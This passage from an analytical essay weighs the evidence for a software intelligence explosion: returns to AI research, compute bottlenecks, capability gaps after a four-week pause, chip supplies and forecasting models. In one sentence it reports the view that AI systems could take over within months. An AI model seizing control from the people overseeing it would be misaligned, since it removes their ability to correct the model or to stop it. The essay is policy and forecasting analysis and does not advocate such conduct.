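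Other evidence suggests that much of the measured progress would not continue on a fixed stock of chips. Some innovations help large training runs far more than small ones. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. As companies built bigger models, the transformer's advantage kept growing without any further discovery, and standard methods counted that growth as new software progress. With fixed chips, a developer would still benefit from such an innovation at its current scale, but the benefit would not grow.

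According to Tadepalli, these experiments account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. But this estimate comes from extrapolating small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if scale is responsible for nearly everything.

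Better data may explain more of the recent progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily, generate synthetic examples and pay for practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually include the resulting gains, even though they don't come from better algorithms. Some of the gains also required computation that is easy to overlook. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation, but the 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model.

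It is unclear whether better data makes an explosion more or less likely. If AI systems can build good practice environments by themselves, data could drive the feedback loop even with a fixed supply of chips. If the gains depend on human experts or on ever larger teacher models, they would stop once software had to improve alone. Companies also spend billions of dollars on data, a research input that counts of authors or papers leave out. If that spending has grown faster than those counts, the estimates of r are too high.

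It is also hard to decide which research such counts should cover. A count limited to language research leaves out some of the work that improved language models, such as residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. A broader count would include a lot of work that had no effect on language models. Chan and colleagues point out that the direction of the error depends on whether the omitted researchers grew in number faster or more slowly than those included. Universities' computing power and staff have probably grown more slowly than those of the companies, so including universities would probably raise r.

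The table shows how much these choices matter. Each row changes one of the two inputs to Tadepalli's calculation of the efficiency returns and keeps the other at its original value.

| Change | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07 |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year | 2.7 |
| Only gains that don't depend on scale count | 0.1 |
| Computing power for experiments counts as research effort | 0.8 |
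| Staff across the whole sector counts, growing 23% a year | 4.4 |

The row on scale matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips by definition doesn't grow. An r of 0.1 is almost certainly too low, since it ignores data and post-training, but any correction for scale lowers the estimate. Epoch AI's essay concludes that an explosion is still possible, but less likely than its author thought before examining the evidence. Better estimates would need figures that only the companies have. Chan and colleagues want to know how the companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

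### A loop that may be too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but sees sharply diminishing returns. Companies have kept up the pace by spending exponentially more, and as ideas become harder to find, they may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. On this view, AI's help with research mostly offsets the growing difficulty of the work and does little to accelerate progress.

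Naam's figure uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists. In the model, people and AI systems together find more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms, combined with computing power for training, produce more capable AI. Acceleration is self-sustaining if it continues with no growth in staff, training computation or any other outside input. This is a stricter test than whether AI is speeding up research today, and even fully automated research might not meet it.

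The best reply comes from Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper. In a METR note (2026), they call their estimates of the model's parameters "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They are least sure how much the search for better algorithms would speed up as AI becomes more capable, and automation would change that relationship. They considered several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but found overwhelming evidence for none of them. They say they can't rule out a rapid and long acceleration.

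Chan and colleagues cite the same paper but reach a more worrying conclusion than Naam. They agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The disagreement is largely about whether the loop's strength today is a good guide to its strength later. Automating half the tasks in a research project may save little time if people still have to do the rest, while automating nearly all of them may save a great deal. Naam's estimate is therefore better evidence about the present than about full automation. Naam also allows for being wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and calls for better data.

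Events since September have not settled the question. In November, after Naam's essay, METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace. But Anthropic's chips and staff were growing too, so the doubling doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself without that growth. Naam is sceptical, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes coming to expect faster progress after seeing AI's advances in fields where a computer can check the answers. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

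Patel could be right about the timing even if r is below 1. Replacing a few thousand researchers with millions would speed up progress a lot at first, though the effect would fade as ideas became harder to find. If r is above 1, growth could be faster than exponential, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that it would head for infinity within a finite time only if the generation time also fell rapidly towards zero.

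### The same four weeks at different values of r

The 95% interval for Tadepalli's efficiency returns, 0.45 to 2.52, is a reasonable range for r under full automation. Converting r into a capability gap also requires λ or β, but comparing growth rates yields only their ratio. Suppose λ is 1, the highest value Jones's theory allows, and two identical developers are four weeks apart, with the leader's software initially doubling every 4.5 months.

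The follower is four weeks behind whichever value of r is right, and the gap starts at 15% to 17%. Eight months later, the gap has shrunk to 6% if r is 0.45. If r is 1.07, it is 17%, hardly more than at the start. If r is 2.52, it has grown to 61%.

Fixing β at 1 instead would make growth at the top of the range much faster, with the software level becoming infinite in just over four months. But λ would then have to be 2.52, so doubling the number of researchers would make research almost six times as fast. This is hard to believe, because the researchers, whether people or machines, would have to divide up the same work.

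The starting pace also matters. If efficiency doubles every nine months, as Tadepalli's pooled figure implies, the initial gap is only about 7%, and it takes twice as long to grow or shrink by the same proportion. The value of r will not stay constant, and Chan and colleagues note that it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. A developer returning from a four-week pause could not tell from the size of the gap how it would change, because all the values of r predict nearly the same gap at that point.

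## Does a fixed supply of chips keep the gap stable?

The growth equation has so far let research labour vary and left the chips inside the constant c. But an automated laboratory needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments, usually by training one model with a proposed change and comparing it with a model without it. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, but it doesn't add chips for testing the researchers' ideas, so a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

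If experiments hold research back in this way, progress slows for everyone, and a four-week delay opens only a small capability gap between developers with equal supplies of chips. But supplies differ, and a modest difference can matter more than the delay.

### How easily labour replaces experiments

The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power describes how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by thinking harder about which ones to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

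E = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, human or artificial, γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power, and σ is the elasticity. This E replaces labour in the growth equation.

If σ is above 1, enough labour can substitute for experiments, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ), a higher threshold. If σ is below 1, the supply of experiments caps research effort, however many researchers there are, so acceleration could continue only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

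The ceiling may still be high. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort at a σ of 0.5, but could raise it 16-fold at 0.8 and about 500-fold at 0.9. An elasticity slightly below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but still allows a few months of very fast progress.

### Estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If a company could easily substitute one for the other, it should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee. Otherwise, it should have kept the mix about the same.

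Their baseline model uses raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and computing power are strong substitutes. Their alternative model uses the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest training runs, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ isn't possible in economic theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

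The same history can support both results. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company with a constant staff buys 100 times as much for research. Its use of raw computing power responded strongly to the price, so σ is 2 by that measure. But if its largest training runs also grew 100-fold, the company can run only as many full-scale experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much relative to a researcher's wage. It hasn't replaced any of these experiments with labour despite the higher price, so σ is 0 when measured in full-scale experiments.

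Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, and they concede that it could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The baseline has better data, but taking account of the size of training runs completely changes its result, which shouldn't happen if raw computing power is the right measure.

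| Data or method | σ, raw computing power | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 estimate is on the opposite side of the threshold from the other baseline estimates. All the data come from companies with at most a few thousand staff, and a laboratory with millions of AI researchers would be far outside that range.

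*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links the length of the tasks AI can complete to growth in computing power. It assumes that investment in computing power drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. The model is useful for exploring what happens if chip supplies slow down under that assumption. But it can't test the assumption, so it isn't evidence for a bottleneck, although it is sometimes read that way.

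### Could a laboratory manage with fewer large experiments?

Researchers already test many ideas on small models and predict how they will perform at full scale. If they could extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the ceiling once, and the laboratory eventually reaches the new one. To remove the bottleneck, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as their numbers grew. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible because people can already extrapolate from very small scales, but they consider the evidence mixed and want more data.

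Innovations that improve performance only in large training runs are the hardest to test with little compute. In an essay on how fast algorithms can advance capabilities, Epoch AI found that some of these innovations gave little benefit in small experiments or even made performance worse. A laboratory that relied on small experiments might have discarded them.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such innovations inflate estimates of r but thinks the error is small. In his hypothetical example, a company triples the size of its training runs in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. If the runs had stayed the same size, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. That is about a quarter fewer doublings, which would lower r by about a quarter and reduce an estimate of 1.2 to below 1. If companies compare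 their models every few months, as Davidson thinks likely, their training runs grow less between comparisons and the error is smaller. He asks companies to publish the figures needed to settle the question.

Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments of a fixed difficulty, such as retraining last year's model, on the same chips. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model, the laboratory can train two experimental models with the computation that one used to take. But developers usually put efficiency gains toward a more capable model, and an experiment on the new model takes as many chips as an experiment on the old one did. The number of frontier-scale experiments then stays the same.

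Some research needs hardly any experiments. An AI system can rewrite a program to run faster and check within minutes that the output hasn't changed. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Such savings add up, but a laboratory that had exhausted them would still need experiments to find better designs and training methods.

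DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips, and Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 model as a test of how much software can improve AI without more of them. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, about what 3,800 chips provide in a month. This shows that a company can train a strong model with little compute, but the figure excludes the experiments that led to the design.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Yet Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true because researchers need computing power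 to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Kaplan's figure allows a rough estimate of how scarce large experiments are. A million of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, perform 10^26 operations in about three days. A developer with that many chips could complete more than a hundred training runs of that size a year if it used them for nothing else. That is a generous supply for a few thousand human researchers, but millions of AI researchers would have to choose their large experiments very carefully.

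### A middle case

Many researchers work with a σ of 1, where labour and computing power both help but neither can fully replace the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Having 100 times as many researchers on the same chips would then speed up progress about 13-fold. The formula also fits a guess in a July note from METR (2026) that making researchers 3.5 times as productive would roughly double the overall pace of research, since 3.5^0.55 is 1.99.

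Tadepalli applies the formula to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed about 80% of the company's acceleration to AI. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong reason to give them more computing power. According to Tadepalli, accounting for that extra computing power reduces AI's share to less than half, and this result doesn't depend on the exact formula. If this is right, much of the recent acceleration would disappear with a fixed supply of chips.

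With these exponents, fully automated progress accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, and most central estimates of r are lower. Even so, if automation suddenly gave a laboratory a hundred times as much research labour, the laboratory would briefly make as much progress in four weeks as it now makes in about a year.

### A limit that slows everyone

Two developers with the same chips and the same need for experiments remain four weeks apart after a four-week delay. A shortage of experiments slows progress, so those four weeks amount to a smaller capability gap.

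In the four-week example, giving labour a weight of 0.55 lowers λ−β from 0.39 to 0.55 × 1.40 − 1.01, or −0.24, so progress slows instead of accelerating. Once the leader's software level has risen a hundredfold, the capability gap is 1.05 instead of 2.09. If extra labour adds nothing, the gap falls to about 1.01 after a tenfold improvement.

A government could impose a similar limit on purpose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, that auditors check the disclosures, and that companies then move chips from capabilities research to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of companies' chips, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

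A year is roughly consistent with the growth in chip supplies. In the example disclosure, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities research, so the cap would cut the computing power for that research to less than a quarter of its previous level. If the company's total computing power quadrupled every year, it would regain that level after about 12 and a half months. A cap that covered every leading developer would also make a week's delay matter less while the cap lasted, because all of them would be progressing more slowly.

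### When one developer has more chips

A developer with 10% more chips can run 10% more experiments and 10% more AI researchers. Its research effort is therefore 10% higher whatever the elasticity, as long as it doesn't use the extra chips to train larger models. At any software level, it progresses 1.1^λ times as fast.

The leader in the four-week example takes 15 months to reach a software level of 370, where its pace is ten times today's. With λ−β held at 0.39, a developer with 10% more chips gets there in 13.6 months if λ is 1, and in 13.1 months if λ is 1.4. That is about six weeks sooner in the first case and two months in the second, so in both cases 10% more chips more than make up for a four-week delay.

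Suppose the developer with more chips stops for the first four weeks and its rival doesn't. With a λ of 1, the developer that stopped trails for about ten months and then overtakes its rival. When the rival reaches ten times today's pace, the developer that stopped has a software level about 2.4 times its rival's. Having 6.5% more chips than its rival would have been enough to make up for the stop by then.

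Unequal chip supplies matter even if progress slows down. With λ−β at −0.3, the gap from a four-week delay shrinks towards zero. But a developer with 10% more chips progresses faster at any given level of software, and its software advantage rises towards 37% if λ is 1. A fixed supply of chips therefore keeps the gap small only if developers have nearly equal supplies.

### Who has the chips

Differences of much more than 10% are common. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They are based on disclosures, press reports and guesses about how Google and Meta divide their chips internally, and Epoch AI stresses that they are tentative.

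| Developer | Computing power (millions of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | slightly under 2 |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 |
| Meta's frontier AI laboratory | roughly 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 |

Together these developers probably used less than half of the world's operating AI chips, which totalled about 16 million H100 equivalents. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic's data centres had 1.4 gigawatts of power and OpenAI's had 1.9. If both companies used the same share of that power for research and λ were 1, OpenAI's 36% advantage would let it reach the 370-fold level about four months sooner than Anthropic.

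Developers may not spend the same share of their chips on research, however, and one with fewer chips can compensate by devoting a larger share. Outsiders have had little information about how developers divide their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation, and comparable figures from its rivals would make estimates like this one much more reliable.

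The ranking can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Including part of a second centre, the rent could reach $15 billion a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both companies pay similar prices, Anthropic's computing power grows by 10% relative to OpenAI's every four months.

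The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that sales of new chips, measured by their computing power, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two companies can outpace the world for a few years by taking a larger share of the supply, but Epoch AI expects them to run out of room to do so unless chip production speeds up dramatically.

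Newer chips are also changing the balance between researchers and experiments. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The potential supply of AI researchers is therefore rising faster than the computing power for testing their ideas, even before their software improves. This makes the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power more important.

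The differences are much larger between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. With a tenth of the chips and a λ of 1, a developer would need 150 months instead of 15 to reach the 370-fold level by its own research. A four-week pause by the leader would barely affect that contest unless the follower could copy the leader.

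### Stopping research while chips keep arriving

A developer that pauses its research usually keeps receiving the chips it has ordered. When it resumes, it has more chips than its rival had at the same software level, so it makes the same progress faster. The rival's lead in calendar time no longer equals the length of the delay, because a developer's pace now depends on the date as well as its software level.

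Suppose both developers' chips quadruple every year, λ is 1, and one developer stops research for four weeks. On the day it resumes, it needs about 3.6 weeks to reach its rival's current level. Five months later it is about two weeks behind, and after a year about one week. These figures hold for any value of β, so they don't depend on whether progress is accelerating. If the rival is by then progressing at ten times today's pace, the capability gap is about 1.4, instead of the 3.1 that a full four-week lag would produce.

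The developer makes up this lost time only if its chip supply keeps growing as fast as its rival's. A rule that stopped research for four weeks but did not affect chip deliveries would leave it less than four weeks behind in the long run. If the rule also delayed new chip deliveries by four weeks while the rival's stayed on schedule, the developer would remain the full four weeks behind.

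## How much progress could four weeks contain?

The progress lost in a short delay, measured in time at today's pace, is the length of the delay multiplied by the speed-up factor, which is the pace of AI progress during the delay divided by today's pace. The table assumes that the pace stays constant during the four weeks.

| Speed-up factor | Progress made in four weeks, at today's pace | Time needed for a year of today's progress |
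|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 3 | 12 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 10 | 40 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 30 | 120 weeks (2.3 years) | 12 days |

OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2, one of its early language models, to the first version of ChatGPT. If AI research were 30 times faster, a developer that stopped for four weeks would lose more than three-quarters of that much progress. Forecasters disagree about how large a speed-up in the table AI research will reach, and how long it would stay at that speed.

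### A simulation of full automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after a developer fully automates its research. They assume the developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a person, so research labour rises 900-fold. After that, the stock of chips stays fixed and nobody stops the work for safety checks or legal review, so the simulation describes a rival that never pauses.

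The first input is the initial speed-up in software progress, compared with its pace between 2020 and 2024. Davidson and Houlden let it range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They draw partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses imply that software progress would become about ten times faster. The researchers' separate guesses about each source of speed-up imply a factor of 28. A simple formula gives a factor of 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Faster thinking helps more than adding researchers because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below most of these estimates, partly because earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

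The second input is r, the returns to research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They reach the median of 1.2 in several steps:

- They start from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision.
- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems.
- They raise it to 4 to include post-training.
- They lower it to 3, because the computing power for experiments stops growing.
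- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers no longer get ever larger hardware to invent algorithms for.
- They lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably decline before full automation arrives.

Most of these steps rest on judgement, and a single one can decide the outcome. Without the doubling for capability, the estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Without the adjustment for hardware, it would be 2.1.

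The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that a human lifetime of learning requires about 10^24 operations and that the first fully automated researcher needs 10^28. Software could then improve by about four powers of ten, with a range of two to six, before AI learned as efficiently as a person. They add another four to ten for learning more efficiently than people do. For example, the brain sees very little data for its size, and even an expert spends only a small part of life studying the relevant subject. They guess that such gains could total up to 14 powers of ten, which they cut to 10 in case some overlap. The total is 6 to 16 powers of ten. The computing power used to develop AI, adjusted for better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

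Each run of the simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges. It then works out how long each doubling of the software level takes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work in parallel, with a median of 0.3. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before automation, so an initial speed-up of 8 shortens the first doubling to 11 days. If r is 1.2, the second takes about 3% less time than the first. The simulation also lowers r by a constant amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. At the median values, r falls below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress slows from then on. Most of the speed in such a run comes from the initial jump, and acceleration adds little.

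Davidson and Houlden assume that growth in computing power supplied half of recent AI progress. Once that growth stops, software advancing at eight times its old pace would make overall progress only four times as fast as before. Four weeks would then contain about 16 weeks of progress at the old pace, or between 4 and 64 weeks across the range of initial speed-ups. At the low end, full automation would only make up for the lost growth in computing power.

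The capability gap could still be large. At the median, the software level doubles about two and a half times in four weeks, so a developer that paused for those weeks just after automation would face a rival with more than five times its research labour.

### What the simulation found

In about 60% of Davidson and Houlden's runs, more than three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. Their results for four months are more relevant to a brief pause. In about 40% of the runs, more than three years of progress fit into four months, an average speed-up of at least 9 times. In about 10%, more than ten years fit into four months, an average speed-up of at least 30 times. They don't expect anyone to sustain that pace for a whole year without a radically new approach to AI. But a developer that paused for four weeks while progress was that fast could lose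 more than two years of progress, even if the average speed-up over the year was far lower.

These percentages describe how widely the inputs vary, and the inputs are largely guesses. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn against taking more than one significant figure seriously. They are especially unsure about the limits of software. The largest historical gain in training efficiency they could cite was about 100-fold, for models at the level of GPT-2, whereas the simulation allows for at least a million-fold.

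They also tested a version in which AI gradually speeds up research over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 18% to 32%, probably because this version starts with higher returns and more room for improvement. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, which makes it the more robust forecast. However, every version uses the same range for the initial jump, and a much smaller jump would undermine that forecast.

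### Forecasts without the jump

Chan and colleagues reach their tenfold pace, at which a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks, in a different way. In their calculation, progress is still at today's pace when full automation arrives, and each doubling of the software level then takes 76% as long as the one before.

This requires much stronger acceleration than Davidson and Houlden expect. The difference λ−β is 0.39 in Chan and colleagues' calculation, while the equivalent figure in the simulation is 0.05 at the median values and 0.43 at the top of the range. At 0.05, a tenfold rise in pace would take 66 doublings, and r would fall below 1 long before then.

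The five-week figure also applies only at ten times today's pace, and the pace is changing fast. In the four-week example, the leader makes 32 weeks of progress at today's pace in the four weeks before it reaches the tenfold pace, and 58 weeks of progress in the next four. The calculation covers only software. If growth in chips supplies half of today's progress and then stops, a tenfold pace in software is only a fivefold pace overall, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about ten weeks.

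The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages. AI first takes over coding. It then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and of selecting and interpreting experiments. In the last stage it improves itself without human researchers. In the fastest simulated explosions, better taste is enough to make each doubling quicker than the last, because each experiment yields more progress and a fixed stock of chips therefore limits progress less. The forecasters acknowledge that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses.

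METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the model for depending too much on how METR's time horizon will grow. Changing one assumption about that growth could move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged similar weaknesses in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times as fast. He also estimated that the added speed doubled every five months. It would have to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so coding would become fully automated in about May 2028. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it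 would take 15 months.

In the August version, a developer must also train a new system before benefiting from better software. According to the AI Futures Project, this change made very fast explosions less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, slowed his forecast further to allow for steps that must happen in sequence. In a quarter of his simulations, AI takes at least six months to go from automated coding to matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

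By November the group expected full automation much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The revision followed METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If Karthik Tadepalli is right that AI's share is less than half, the case for 2027 is considerably weaker.

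Others reacted just as strongly to METR's estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause, though many remain sceptical. If full automation came earlier, progress could reach the lower rows of the table sooner, but the earlier date wouldn't show how far down the table progress will go.

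### Why the loop needs time

If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, infinitely many ever-shorter doublings would fit into about 19 months, and the software level would become infinite. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous, as if every discovery by an AI system were put to use immediately. But a developer has to build, train and deploy each new system, so each cycle of improvement takes time, called the generation time.

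If every turn takes the same time, a developer can complete only a finite number of turns before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount to the software level, so the level can rise extremely steeply but is still finite on that date. For example, if each turn adds the square of the current level, the level never reaches infinity, although it would on a fixed date under the continuous version of this rule.

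An asymptote requires the turns of the loop to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, then run twice as fast on the new ones. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Ord thinks real turns are very unlikely to shorten towards zero like this. Some loops take only seconds per turn, as when an AI rewrites the software tools around it, but they change a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. Better pre-training takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades.

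Ord also warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. If each generation is a bigger improvement than the last, the doubling time shrinks even though the generation time stays the same. He suggests governments might require companies to report their generation times.

A four-week pause could lose much more than four weeks of progress even if an asymptote is ruled out. Ord points out that AI research running at a constant ten times its human pace would produce a decade of progress every year. At that rate, a four-week pause would lose what would take 40 weeks at the human pace.

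### Training runs of three months or more

Training may be the most important slow step. Chan and colleagues note that the longest runs now take three months or more. At the median initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the software level would double about eight times during a 13-week run.

Suppose each generation takes 13 weeks and two otherwise identical developers are four weeks apart. The follower then has a weaker system than the leader for four weeks out of every 13 and an equally good one for the other nine. If progress were ten times as fast as today, each generation would add two and a half years of progress at today's pace, so the follower would alternate between being level with the leader and being two and a half years behind. If each generation took one week instead, the leader would always be four generations ahead, but each generation would add only ten weeks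 of progress at today's pace.

Developers can avoid a long training run by improving an existing model through post-training, or shorten the run by using more efficient methods. Cutting a 13-week run to four weeks on the same chips would take slightly more than a threefold gain in efficiency, and the developer couldn't also use that gain to make the model more capable.

Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which training time has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and each halving uses up one doubling of the software level. The results barely changed, though the initial speed-up in both versions already allowed for training time. The AI Futures Project, which simulates the training run itself, found a clearer slowdown. Chan and colleagues are uncertain how far developers can avoid being slowed by training time.

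### How many researchers can work at once

Adding researchers can also stop speeding up a four-week project long before it ends. In Jones's equation, each doubling of research labour speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. If λ is 0.5, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress a thousand times faster. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't hold for very large increases. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

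AI research has similar limits. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a developer run more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers also need to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology". Whichever is scarcer, research labour or parallelization technology, limits the pace of progress.

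If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than research labour grows but faster than the software improves, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an explosion on fixed inputs still requires an r of at least 1, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to produce one.

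Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and experiment records. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain when AIs replace human researchers. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

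Nobody has measured how much these limits matter. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. This experiment would be directly relevant to short delays, because a developer could improve how its AI researchers work together over a year, but in four weeks it would mostly have to rely on its existing methods.

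Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. AI researchers can also become more intelligent, and his limit on numbers doesn't apply to intelligence.

### How much research AI does now

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% took no time and people did everything else as before, one task after another, the work would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the remaining work, so the true speed-up could be higher.

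OpenAI's GPT-6 can't yet do some of the research work that the company's staff can. According to Chan and colleagues, it fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which take experienced researchers hours or days.

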